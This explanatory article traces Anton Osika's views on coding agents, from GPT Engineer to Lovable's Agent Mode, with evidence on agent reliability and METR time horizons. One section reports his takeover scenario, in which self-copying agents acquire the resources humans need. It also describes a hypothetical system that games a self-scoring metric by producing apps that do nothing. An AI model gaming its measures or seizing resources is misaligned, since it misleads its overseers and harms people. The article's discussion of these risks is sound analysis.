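# Anton Osika on what autonomous coding agents can do and where they are heading

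## Who Anton Osika is and what GPT Engineer was built to show

Anton Osika is a Swedish engineer and the co-founder and chief executive of Lovable, a Stockholm company whose product builds web applications from requests in ordinary language. He trained as a physicist. In AIAW Podcast's *AI-based software engineering*, a November 2024 interview, he described a summer at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, where he saw very clever people working extremely hard on a problem and making hardly any progress. He decided he would be more useful in industry. He became the first employee of Sana, an AI company, and later co-founded another, Depict. Programmers outside Sweden mostly first heard of him in June 2023, when he released GPT Engineer, a free tool that wrote a whole small program from one written request. Since then he has talked at length, largely on podcasts, about how much of software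 development AI can take over.

A large language model, or "model" for short, is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text or code in reply to a request. Its context is the code, error messages and other information it receives with that request. A model alone only returns text, so a person or another program has to run the code and see whether it works.

A coding agent closes that gap. The model writes code, runs it or uses some other tool, looks at the result and decides its next step. This cycle, repeated with no fixed number of steps, is called the agent loop. For example, an agent asked for a login page might write one, start the application, get an error about a missing package, install the package, restart the application and stop once the page loads. In a fixed chain of model calls, programmers set the order of the steps in advance and models fill in each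 one. GPT Engineer was called an agent in its own instructions from the start, but by these definitions it was mostly a fixed chain.

### The argument at Depict

Osika says GPT Engineer came out of a disagreement. He and his colleagues at Depict, including Oliver Edholm, liked to have what he calls philosophical dinner discussions about how things would change. He argued that people would very soon combine large language models into systems able to "replace most of the work that we do in software engineering". He felt that nobody was being imaginative enough about this, so he spent a few weekends writing a demonstration. He gave a similar account in Sana's *Building AI for the 99%* in 2026, saying that most people had not understood what he was talking about and that he had wanted to prove a point.

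Osika claims that the gains come from building a system around the model instead of asking it single questions. He also makes a much larger claim, that agents will soon do most of the work. A few weekends of programming could support the first claim but could do little to support the second.

### What the 2023 tool did

Osika created the public repository for the code on 29 April 2023, according to GPT-Engineer's *Repository Overview*, and announced the tool on 10 June. He demonstrated it with the old computer game Snake. The GPT Engineer README (the software's introductory file) and the published code show what happened when a user asked for a program like that.

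1. The user made an empty folder, wrote the request in a plain text file called "prompt", and typed a command in the terminal, the window where programmers enter commands as text, to point the tool at the folder.
2. The tool sent the request to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with an instruction to ask about anything unclear. The user could answer each question or type "c" to move on, in which case the model had to make its own assumptions and state them. The questions ended when the model replied that it had nothing to clarify.
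3. The model wrote the entire program in one long reply. The tool cut the reply into separate files and saved them.
4. In another call the model received those files and wrote a short start script, which would install any other software the program needed and then launch it.
5. The tool displayed the script, waited for the user's permission and ran it.

That is the default order in GPT-Engineer's *Steps Module*, the documentation from mid-2023, and the finer details come from a later version of the code. The tool stopped after step 5. If the snake passed through walls, or the program never started, the user had to notice. GPT Engineer's *Source code for gpt_engineer.core.default.steps* shows that the program prints a note suggesting that users whose code does not work try running it another way. The program does not send anything from the run back to the model.

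Users could choose other sequences, including one in which the model wrote a specification first, then tests, then the code. Two of the nine sequences in the 2023 documentation included a step for fixing errors, but it came before the program ran, so the model had to check its code without any real error messages. *Text to Code Base*, a June 2023 news report in The Decoder, describes plans on Osika's roadmap to feed errors back to GPT-4 automatically and to let the tool decide what to do next, which together amount to an agent loop.

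A later version added an optional repair loop, shown in GPT Engineer's *Source code for gpt_engineer.tools.custom_steps*. It runs the start script, and if the script fails, it sends the model the original request, the output and the errors, applies the changes that come back, and tries again, up to ten times. This is close to an agent loop, but how well it works depends heavily on the check. The loop stops as soon as the script finishes without reporting a failure, so it would accept a Snake game in which the snake cannot turn left.

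GPT Engineer also had more mundane limits. Users needed some Python, a terminal and a paid key to OpenAI's models. To carry a preference from one project to the next, they edited the tool's instruction files by hand. The earliest GPT Engineer README suggested that extra reasoning steps should make the tool more reliable and "not miss requested functionality", which implies that it sometimes left out features users had asked for. The method suited small programs because the call for the start script included the full text of every file, and a large company's code would have exceeded the model's context limit many times over.

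On 22 June 2023, Osika wrote that GPT Engineer was in its infancy and asked for good developers to take the lead on it. The Decoder's reporter had seen only demonstrations and no production use. Within two weeks of its announcement, the project had more than 26,000 stars, which are GitHub's version of bookmarks and a sign of curiosity. By late July it had about 39,400. The tool showed that one request and a handful of model calls could produce a small program that ran, which was news to many people in mid-2023. It did not settle whether the same approach would work for most of software engineering.

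### Why he built for people who cannot code

Osika told the AIAW hosts that starting a company was a much more serious decision than writing the tool. He told Sana that he had not been sure he would work in this area if he founded something new. He decided to because far fewer than 1% of people are developers and, as he saw it, every company making AI tools for programming was building for them. He wanted an interface for everybody else.

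His view of code completion follows from this. Completion tools, such as GitHub's Copilot, suggest the next lines while a developer types, and in November 2024 they were how most developers used AI. Osika called completion "just a short, temporary period" in software development. In the future, he said, people would talk to an AI system and not look at the code. He argued that programmers had moved from zeros and ones to increasingly abstract languages, and that plain English was next. He credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the line about English being the hottest new programming language. Completion speeds up people who still read and write code, so if they soon stop doing that, even a better completion tool will become obsolete.

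The historical argument is weaker than it first looks. Programmers can ignore machine code because the compiler, which translates their source code into it, is dependable. A model can return two quite different programs for the same English sentence, and either may be wrong, so somebody has to inspect the result even if nobody inspects the code. Osika conceded much of this in the same conversation. His ideal was an interface that does whatever the user says within seconds, but he said that the path there "does require humans in the loop a lot", and that someone who understood the technical concepts could still take a project further than a designer could. He did not say how many years he meant by "short".

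Osika's stated motive for building GPT Engineer fits the evidence from 2023 less well than the rest of his account. An AIAW host asked whether he wanted to show that AI could do the job, save himself time, or let people who cannot program build software, and he picked the last. But the tool ran in a terminal, and its README described the project as "the open platform for devs to tinker with". He told Sana that realizing there was a wider audience led to the company, and that version seems more likely to be right.

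The company's first commercial product was also called GPT Engineer, which adds to the confusion. Google's *GPT Engineer*, a short profile, describes a browser-based service for founders and hobbyists that turned written requests or sketches into websites and web applications, always with the same small set of programming tools. Osika considered this narrowness a strength because his team could study each common failure and write the fix into the system's instructions. They could not do this to the same degree for an assistant that has to work with any existing code. The team had also tried a more complex multi-agent prototype and abandoned it.

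### The company since then

- **Late 2023.** Osika and Fabian Hedin, now chief technology officer, founded the company. The date is from TechCrunch's *Lovable says it has hit $500M in annualized revenue* (2026).
- **21 November 2024.** The commercial product launched. It took the name Lovable the following month, according to MacManus (2026), in *The Future of SaaS Is Apps That Agents Can Use*.
- **Early 2025.** Annual recurring revenue, meaning current subscription income scaled up to a full year, reached $10 million two months after launch, with a team of 15. Lenny's Newsletter's *Building Lovable* has the figures.
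- **July 2025 to February 2026.** Recurring revenue went from $100 million to $200 million in November and $400 million in February, by the count of the business site Founded.
- **December 2025.** Investors put in $330 million at a valuation of $6.6 billion. Osika said the money would help Lovable become "the last piece of software" that companies and developers need, as Nolan (2025), in *Lovable hits $6.6 billion valuation*, reported.
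- **12 August 2026.** The company raised another $400 million, this time at $13.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (2026).
- **September 2026.** Hedin gave revenue as $600 million at a conference in Amsterdam, which Constantin (2026), in *Now you can have an agent navigate it*, covered for The Next Web.

The revenue figures all come from the company. They are good evidence that people will pay for a tool that builds software on request, but much weaker evidence of how much of an engineer's work the product does, because customers pay for their subscriptions whether they finish an application or abandon an experiment.

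Osika runs and part-owns a business whose valuation depends on the expectation that agents will keep improving and that people who cannot code will use them to build things that matter. Nearly every forecast he makes is therefore also a reason to buy the product or invest in the company. He says he held the central belief before he had anything to sell, and the repository is older than the company, which is some evidence that the belief did not start as a sales pitch. But his accounts of the Depict dinners date from 2024 and later, when he was already selling.

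### Where his views are on record

The fullest source for his early thinking is the two-hour AIAW interview, recorded shortly before the launch, which he said was coming "later this month". He gave more long interviews in January, March (on the Lenny's Newsletter podcast) and June 2025. The Sana conversation is from 2026. Most recently, Ayesha Javed of TIME interviewed him in September 2026 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. *“We’re way past vibes,” says Lovable’s Anton Osika* (Constantin, 2026) reports on that session. "Vibes" refers to vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code without reading it closely.

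Most of these appearances were in friendly settings. Sana's host, Joel Hellermark, is Osika's former employer. According to the Lenny's Newsletter page, its host may be an investor in the companies he discusses. *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) lists Salesforce's venture arm among Lovable's returning investors. Hard follow-up questions are rare, so a claim that went unchallenged has not necessarily been tested.

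The wording of the AIAW and Sana transcripts also needs some care, because both were generated by software and contain errors. In the AIAW transcript, Depict appears as "the PICT". In the Sana transcript, some of Hellermark's questions run into Osika's answers under Osika's name, so in places readers can tell who is speaking only from what the sentence means.

The Sana page also has no date, which matters because Osika discusses there what agents still cannot do. He refers to the one and a half years since launch, which suggests about May 2026. He also mentions 40 million people building on the platform, though he almost certainly meant projects. Lovable told TechCrunch in June 2026 that it had passed 50 million projects and was adding a million a week, so it would have reached 40 million by about mid-April at the latest. These dates are only a few weeks apart, which rounding could explain,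 so spring 2026 is the best estimate. A date outside the first half of that year would be hard to reconcile with either clue.

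## How long an agent should work without a person

In March 2024 the American company Cognition demonstrated Devin, a coding agent that it presented as a software engineer able to do whole tasks. Osika's team thought Cognition's approach might be promising and built a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide a task and pass messages to one another. Osika told the AIAW Podcast in November 2024 that the team had thrown the system away, though he called it "extremely cool".

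The prototype failed more often than a simpler design. It was also slow, so a user could wait for minutes and then get nothing usable. Osika was bothered most that users didn't know what had gone wrong when it failed. He gave no failure rates to support the comparison, but he had little reason to criticize his own team's work.

### One large call with small ones around it

The team replaced the prototype with a fixed chain of model calls. By Osika's account, a request to change an application went through roughly these steps:

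1. Small, fast models, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, picked out the files and other information that the request concerned. The team called this "hydrating" the main prompt.
2. The system sent that selection to one larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with the request and the team's standing instructions. This model changed the code, answered a question or took some other action.
3. More fast models followed up. Osika did not say what they did.

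The team had tried skipping the first step and sending the model all the code, since most projects were small. That was slower and more expensive, and the model gave worse answers when it had to look at many things. If the owner of a booking site wants a bigger calendar, the model needs the calendar's code and perhaps the page around it, but not forty other files.

When the chain failed, the engineers changed the instructions, tried the new version by hand, and then ran it on a library of past cases to check that nothing else had broken. They were therefore correcting in advance many of the mistakes that an agent would try to correct during a run.

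Osika concluded from this experience that developers should write ordinary code for as much of the problem as they can, and then add "as little AI as possible" for the rest. He said they can add more model calls if one is not enough, but should try to avoid a chain so long that it starts to resemble an agent. He disagreed with people who thought everything should now be an agent.

This was good advice in late 2024, because ordinary code is cheap to run and gives the same result every time, but Osika did not expect it to hold forever. Anders Arpteg, one of the hosts, asked whether a model that had learned to plan its own steps would be a big advance over one that followed steps written by programmers. Osika said it would, and that there would eventually be much less code and "much more just the LLM". Until then, he wanted steps that people could trace to find the cause of a failure.

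### Letting the AI run its own code

Another of Osika's remarks in that interview seems to conflict with the rule. When he programs, he runs the code, checks whether it works and steps through it to find the fault. He said that letting the AI do the same could have a bigger impact than a more intelligent model. He called this "a bit crazy" and added that he would not have said it a few months earlier.

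I think it is about half right to read this as an early argument for agent loops. A check can be one more fixed step, in which the system runs the program once, sends any error back to the model once and stops. But fixing one error often exposes another, and nobody knows beforehand how many rounds a program will need. A system that keeps going until the program works is running an agent loop. This was the obvious way to get most of the benefit Osika wanted, but it was also the design he was telling people to avoid.

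Osika's caution came from experience. He had been one of the first people to feed a model's output back into it in a loop, and he said that the model got confused and produced less and less useful work. This was still happening in November 2024. He thought a later reasoning model could keep improving in such a loop, provided the system could reliably measure what "better" meant. Running the code measures only part of that.

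### The argument from unpredictability

Osika made his fullest case against open-ended agents in January 2025, two months after the launch, in Cognitive Revolution's *Software Supernova*. The host, Nathan Labenz, used "agent" for any system with some delegated authority to make decisions, while Osika meant only a system running a very open-ended agent loop.

He granted that such a loop is more general, since nobody has to foresee the steps. But it takes an unpredictable amount of time, and if it also fails sometimes, the user is waiting for something that may not work. Osika thought that made for a terrible product. He wanted to make the product as fast and reliable as possible before letting it take more than one step.

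Osika's objection depends on the combination of unpredictable waits and unreliable results. People accept unpredictable waits from a good builder, and unreliable results from a search engine because they can try again in a second. So his objection should weaken as models become more reliable, even if their running times stay as hard to predict.

When an outside service returned an error during a live demonstration, Labenz asked Osika whether a more agentic product would try to fix the error by itself. Osika called that "a very reasonable thing to do" but said Lovable had a few reasons not to "unleash it like that for now". Labenz asked what they were, but then described his own trouble with Devin. He had been switching between several coding tools, and by the time he returned to Devin it might be on its 87th iteration. He could not tell what it was working on or which parts worked. He wanted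 limited agency, where the AI would take one request, try to carry it out and test the product.

Osika said Lovable staff already had a hidden agent mode. It was not yet reliable and pleasant to use, but he thought it would be "very soon", and said it would be at the top of the roadmap in the next few weeks. Meanwhile, his colleague Isaak Sundeman was copying error logs into the chat by hand, and Osika described the human supervisor as the quality assurance.

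### The case for handing over the work

OpenAI's Codex team took nearly the opposite view in 2025. Their coding agent worked for up to 30 minutes on its own computer in the cloud and produced a pull request, a proposed change for a developer to review. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, product lead Alexander Embiricos distinguished delegating to an AI from pairing with it. A person who delegates can start many jobs at once instead of doing one at a time on their own computer. He was delighted when a new user ran 20 tasks in a day or even an hour.

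He also recommended trying a hard task several times. At 1 a.m. before the launch, an engineer had Codex try four times to fix an animation bug that the team had been stuck on for hours. One of the attempts fixed it.

This is a good answer to Osika. An unpredictable wait matters little if nobody is waiting, and three failures matter little if the user can recognize that the fourth attempt is good. But that ability depends on the user. An engineer can read four proposed changes, while someone who cannot code can click through four versions of an application and may not notice that one of them exposes customers' data. Lovable drew a similar contrast in *We gave our agent a vent tool* (2026), pointing out that engineers who get stuck can usually do the work manually or guide the agent.

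Many early testers did not find Codex very useful, and its team had to teach new users to run tasks in parallel. Users also often could not specify a complex task precisely before one of the half-hour sessions, so the agent needed to propose a plan for them to approve.

Cognition advertised Devin as a "collaborative AI teammate", but it also had early evidence that better models would make loops work. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* reported that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, often backtracked and considered other options. With it, Devin was more likely to find the root cause of an error instead of treating the symptoms. Osika told the AIAW hosts that o1 had not had a big impact because few tasks needed that kind of reasoning, though he expected its successors to be a big improvement. I think he underrated o1, because an agent that can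 abandon a bad approach is much safer to leave alone.

Still, Osika was right about Devin at the time. He had tried it and found that users did not reliably get what they asked for, though he allowed that some large companies might find it worth their time. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) describes an outside test from January 2025 that supports his view. A team at the research lab Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks and recorded 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results. They found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and they lost a lot of time trying to salvage failed attempts. The sample is small, and the test is nearly two years old, so it doesn't show how well current agents work.

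Some users favored dividing the work between the person and the agent. An engineer at Liquid AI, who had also been disappointed at first, advised people in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) to expect Devin to complete 30–50% of the work and to break large functions into smaller ones that are easier to test. A Stanford researcher who had used Devin for a month argued in *Hands-on Experience with Devin* for agents that collaborate with their users. In the researcher's experiments, such agents beat fully autonomous ones 86% of the time in travel planning, 74% in analyzing tables and 66% in writing up related research, as judged by real users. None of these tasks involved building an application, so the results support Osika only indirectly.

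Agents have since become far better at long tasks. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes systems that make progress for hours, days or weeks and recover from failures.

### Agent Mode arrives

Lovable gave its AI more autonomy in stages. On 24 April 2025 it released a chat agent that could search files, read logs and query databases over several steps but could not change the source code, as TestingCatalog's *Lovable 2.0 introduces Chat Mode Agent alongside Multiplayer support* (2025) reported. This was a sensible place to start, since an agent that can only read may waste time but will not break the application.

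Lovable then released a test version of Agent Mode, which lets the AI take several steps by itself before returning to the user. Plushcap's *Introducing Agent Mode (Beta)* describes it as an optional setting that Lovable rolled out gradually. On 23 July 2025, six months after Osika's "very soon", Lovable made Agent Mode the default for new users and kept the old design as a "legacy mode" (Lovable, 2025).

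In Agent Mode, the AI explores the project's code, makes changes across several files, fixes problems and finishes with a summary. It can also search the web, fetch pages and generate images. Lovable had built the automatic error-fixing that Labenz had asked about in January. The company reported that the new mode reduced errors by 91%, but the announcement does not define an error or describe the tasks behind the figure. The figure suggests that the new design worked much better than the old one, but I would not rely on the exact number.

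The unpredictability remained, and some of it now affected what users paid. Lovable now charged according to the work done, so turning a button gray cost 0.5 credits, adding a login cost 1.2, and making a landing page with images cost 1.7. Other requests could cost several credits.

Alexandre Pesant, Lovable's AI lead, said in TWIML AI's *Vibe Coding's Uncanny Valley with Alexandre Pesant* (2025) that the company had tried a complex agent architecture, which failed, then switched to a simpler workflow and later returned to agents.

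According to a later product page, Lovable's agent can open the application in a browser, click its buttons, take screenshots, and write and run tests on request. That is close to what Osika wanted in November 2024. The company says its newer version has 70% fewer stalled builds and 40% fewer errors.

In May 2026 Lovable added subagents, helpers that work in parallel to research the code, review the build or digest documents. They appear in an activity log so that users can trace decisions to their source, according to CommunityOne's *Lovable Adds Parallel Subagents for Faster Builds*. On 24 September 2026 Rouzbeh Delavari described on Lovable's blog how its agents work together through "trajectories, inboxes, and activations". The names suggest that each agent has a recorded history, a place where messages wait for it and periods when it is running. The system is built on an event log inspired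 by Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. The agents also carry on when Lovable updates its own software, which matters most for agents that run for a long time.

This is closer to the prototype the team threw away than to the chain that replaced it. The log addresses Osika's main complaint about the prototype, at least for users who can understand the log.

In Journal du Net's *L'objectif de Lovable est de devenir le cofondateur de votre start-up* (2026), Hedin outlined the company's plan for a proactive agent that helps users with more than generating code. Osika may or may not describe it the same way.

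### Did he change his mind?

I think Osika has mostly not changed his mind. In January 2025 he said the product should become fast and reliable before it took more steps, and his team was already experimenting with an agent mode. In 2026 he told Sana that the product had changed since launch because of the tools around the agent, the way Lovable combines different models, and models that were improving almost every month. That is consistent with the technology having largely met his condition. But Lovable no longer follows his broader advice from November 2024, to avoid anything that resembles an agent.

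Osika still has one reason not to leave an agent alone too long at the start, and it applies even to a reliable agent. He told Sana that some early versions of Lovable began by asking for requirements, while others sent agents off to propose plans and spawn sub-agents. The team learned that people contribute the most when they quickly have something to react to. A first version shows them that it is not at all what they had in mind, or helps them understand what they were looking for. A flawless agent that worked alone for a day could still build the wrong thing, because the user did not yet know what they wanted. The Codex team's trouble with specifying tasks supports his point.

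This reason is strongest for new products and much weaker when people already know what they want. In August 2026, Alexander Lebedev described on Lovable's blog how the company had moved its own 850,000-line website to a different framework. Agents did most of the work, and there was one 11-minute incident. Nobody needed to see a quick first version to find out what the website should do.

It is harder to judge whether Agent Mode is reliable enough for Lovable's customers. Benjamin Verbeek, a Lovable engineer, argued in a 2026 talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) that it isn't enough for the agent to usually make progress if the user can't finish. A nontechnical user may leave the first time the agent really gets stuck, so many could still give up even after a 91% reduction in errors.

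## How fast coding agents improve and where they still fail

If users leave when an agent gets stuck, Lovable depends heavily on how quickly models stop getting stuck. In November 2024 Osika was surprisingly unenthusiastic about the models' progress, given that he had built GPT Engineer to show how much they would soon be able to do.

### Better models, or better use of them

Anders Arpteg asked Osika on the AIAW Podcast whether models that anyone can download would catch up with closed ones. Osika thought they would, partly because he was seeing "diminishing return on the IQ points". His example was o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. He said it was exceptional at physics and mathematics, but slow, hard to predict and seldom necessary. He had higher hopes for o2 and o3.

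Osika thought the biggest effect on the world would come from using existing models well. In his product, that meant choosing the right files, correcting recurring mistakes and letting the AI check its own work. He thought better models would also bring a gain of "maybe the same order of magnitude".

Arpteg objected that o1 had far outperformed other models on reasoning benchmarks. He also said that models could learn to plan their own steps. That would make Osika's estimate hard to test, because gains that used to come from clever engineering would then count as gains from a better model.

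By January 2025 Osika had found reasoning models useful when the AI was stuck and had to reason from first principles about an uncommon situation, and he told Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI's were the best for this. Lovable planned to try its fastest chain of models first, then offer a deeper analysis by larger, slower ones if that failed. He also expected Lovable's "tricks" to matter less as models became more intelligent.

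Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration on several measures, which seems to have started with the reasoning models of 2024. Those measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers during training, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses OpenAI's figures for how badly 13 models predict the next piece of text in material from the company's own codebase. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

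However, Osika's claim was mainly about how much someone building an ordinary application would gain from extra intelligence. Models could improve quickly without helping that person. The best evidence against his 2024 view is his own statement to Sana in 2026 that more intelligence of one particular kind, the ability to step back and re-plan, would be "the biggest unlock".

### Connecting GPT Engineer to itself

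Arpteg also asked whether GPT Engineer, if connected to itself, would keep improving without human control until it reached a singularity. Osika said no, because his own early loops had become confused. Arpteg then imagined an o5 that could edit its own source code, collect data, train itself and deploy the result. Osika thought even an o4 would slowly get better if people set it up to "reliably measure what better means".

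That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a system that builds applications scores itself by how many start without an error. It could get a perfect score by producing applications that do nothing. A useful score would have to measure whether users got what they wanted, which is much harder to compute.

Osika made a stronger claim a few minutes later, after Arpteg brought up the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules for squares on a grid produce elaborate patterns. Arpteg asked whether current models could build something profound if people connected them correctly. Osika loved the idea. He said that "already today, with the right wiring", a system would become better and better, and that nobody could predict where it would end. He compared such a system to the first self-replicating molecules and thought it might even be possible to add a self-sustaining energy supply and machinery to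 repair the chips.

The two answers are compatible only if the right wiring includes the reliable measure of "better" that Osika had just asked for. In that case, the second answer gives little information about the systems that existed in 2024. At the time, his team could use its commercial product to edit the product's own front end, but not its more complex servers.

AI now seems to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined this from inside a leading lab in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The uncertainty range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most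 of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Helping researchers work faster is also some way from the unattended loop that Arpteg described.

At the end of the AIAW conversation, Osika said of the long-run outcome, "The default thing that happens is survival of the fittest and humans die." He argued that some agents would have a stronger drive than others to copy themselves and acquire resources. Those agents would leave more copies, so the drive would spread, and eventually they would take the energy and other resources that people need, even if they didn't hate anyone. He thought humans had escaped a similar fate among themselves because birth control broke the link between sex and reproduction.

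Arpteg replied that humans have not wiped out every less intelligent species, and that cooperation has proved an advantage. Osika hoped Arpteg was right and suggested that agents might agree on a one-child policy for themselves. He called his argument "first level thinking" and expected people to avoid the default outcome because they would see it coming. He thought the biggest risk was that people with great power would be naive, for example if China and the United States each felt they had to build a military AI as fast as possible.

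The argument is plausible for agents that copy themselves, vary and compete, but much weaker for an agent that stops when it has finished someone's booking page. Osika was vaguer about how people would prevent the bad outcome. He mostly relied on them to be civilized and think about the problem.

### Where building an application went wrong

In the same interview, Osika said his team had reliably solved front ends for new applications, but that back ends were harder. The product aimed to cover about 80% of applications, including inventory tools, customer portals and dashboards. With 10 or 20 features, though, an application became complex and building it became "a frustrating experience". At around 20 features, he said, he would bring in his engineers.

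In January 2025, Osika said that adding components makes the work "exponentially more error prone" because each one has to connect correctly to others. As a rough illustration, five parts have 10 possible pairs and 20 parts have 190. If every pair interacted and each connection worked 98% of the time, all the connections would work in about 82% of five-part applications and 2% of 20-part ones. Real applications have far fewer connections, but the chance of at least one fault still rises quickly as parts are added.

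Osika also estimated how often users would have trouble building a simple application. He thought a fairly technical person could build one very reliably. Someone less technical could succeed with patience, but had at least a 50% chance of running into problems. There was perhaps a 10% chance that it would take an enormous amount of time and leave the person feeling really stuck. He made these guesses halfway through a live demonstration, and they were candid for a chief executive describing a product that had launched two months earlier.

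In the demonstration, Nathan Labenz needed a new washing machine and asked for an application that would compare products. A user would paste in links, and an AI model would decide which features mattered and compare the products on them. Isaak Sundeman did most of the building.

Lovable quickly produced a front end with a compare button that did nothing yet. The application then needed three outside services: Supabase for the back end, Firecrawl to fetch text from web pages and an OpenAI model to analyze it. Firecrawl rejected the application's requests. Lovable could not yet read the relevant error logs, so Sundeman pasted them in. He also added Firecrawl's current documentation, because a model may have learned an older version of a service. The application could then fetch pages, but it labeled everything an "unknown product".

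After more changes, the application worked for washing machines. Then, when they tried headphones, Firecrawl failed. Osika saw from the error code that the fault was on Firecrawl's side, but Lovable had started trying to fix the application.

Getting a good comparison table took 17 edits and about an hour of conversation. Osika then started from scratch and had a working version in three edits. He said he would have expected that result and that Sundeman had had "the worst luck I've ever seen".

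Luck is only part of the explanation, because Osika already knew which service to use and what to ask for. His version also had no Supabase back end, so users had to type their own access keys into the page. He had skipped the back end in his hurry and wished he hadn't. Sundeman pointed out that the simpler design would probably produce far fewer errors. Even so, an Amazon page contained too much text for the OpenAI model, so Lovable cut the text to 4,000 characters. Labenz guessed that this would remove the useful part.

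Someone who cannot code would have struggled to tell whether a failure came from a badly written request or an outage at another company. Osika thought people who were good at undoing failed changes should need about a dozen edits to build a product with one main feature. A product with many features would take hundreds, and the AI would also start having trouble with the larger codebase.

By 2026 his complaint had changed. He told Sana that the "most stupid things" he saw came from a model that tried a few approaches and then got stuck or kept looping, without reassessing what it was trying to achieve. He had seen similar confusion in his earliest loops, though models now do far more before they get confused. He also wanted improvements in context, meaning what people can give a model and how it finds information for itself.

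### Changing the engine of a running car

In that conversation, Osika divided software engineering into two parts. The first was building something from scratch, which he thought AI was very close to solving, with success now depending mostly on learning how to instruct it. The second was changing a complicated product that already has many users, which he compared to replacing a car's engine while it is running. He thought this second part still needed proper software engineers to weigh the trade-offs and work systematically to reduce the risks.

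Osika gave two estimates of how close AI was to doing this. He first described it as something "no one has solved yet, and we're not that close either". About a minute later, he said of an existing complex product, "I don't think we're so far either".

He may have meant that current systems fail but that the missing piece is small. After the second estimate, he added that the AI needs context on everything that can go wrong, which is a demanding requirement. For example, a customer's accountant might rely on the order of the columns in a monthly export. The code may not mention this, and no test will fail when an agent rearranges the columns.

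Even the code can be too long for a model to take in. Labenz said on Cognitive Revolution that his own small application was about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. He pasted nearly all of it into ChatGPT and had begun cutting parts to stay under the limit. Osika said Lovable got very far by having AI search for the relevant code, but he would not go into detail.

Evidence from established projects favors the more cautious estimate. SWE-bench tests agents on real problems from open-source projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed, citing poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions. The article is from April 2026, and newer agents may do better.

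Lovable's move of its own website to a new framework is evidence to the contrary, since agents did most of the work on a large product in use. But this was one project at a company that specializes in coding agents, and its engineers knew the website well. It shows that agents can change a live product with expert supervision, whereas most of Lovable's customers would need agents to do so without it.

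### What METR's time horizons add

METR has the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run models on the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The usual method assumes that difficulty for the AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which gives a curve like this:

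$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

METR (2026) estimated that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, growing a little over threefold a year. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* gives a horizon of about two hours for o3, one of the models Osika had higher hopes for, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's later Opus 4.6. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Anyone who expected slow progress because of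 Osika's 2024 remark about diminishing returns would have been badly wrong.

Still, a 12-hour horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. If *β* were 1, the same model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about three hours, and 99% of tasks that take about seven minutes. The 99% figure relies on extrapolating the curve a long way, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short. But 99% is closer than 50% to the reliability a shop owner needs from a checkout page.

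The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

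Osika's second kind of engineering is also the kind these tasks represent least well. METR describes them as much "cleaner" than real work. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse when they had to use judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none useful, though newer models came closer to the required standard.

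The same article reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap at an 80% success rate. The horizons he estimated from METR's trend and a general capability index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on how he matched the models, but a gap near that size would support the more pessimistic of Osika's two estimates.

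Osika has given few forecasts with dates. In June 2025, on The Next Wave's *No-Code App Building, AGI, Solo Founders, and the Future of Software* (2025), Matt Wolfe asked him to define artificial general intelligence, or AGI. His favorite definition was the point when AI can do "anything you could hire a human remote worker for", but he did not say when that would happen. Wolfe also mentioned predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that one person would soon build a billion-dollar company, and Osika did not offer a date for that either. Companies hire remote engineers to keep complicated products running, so by his definition AGI cannot arrive until AI can do that work, including making major changes to a product while it is in use.

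## What is left for engineers, and who should build software

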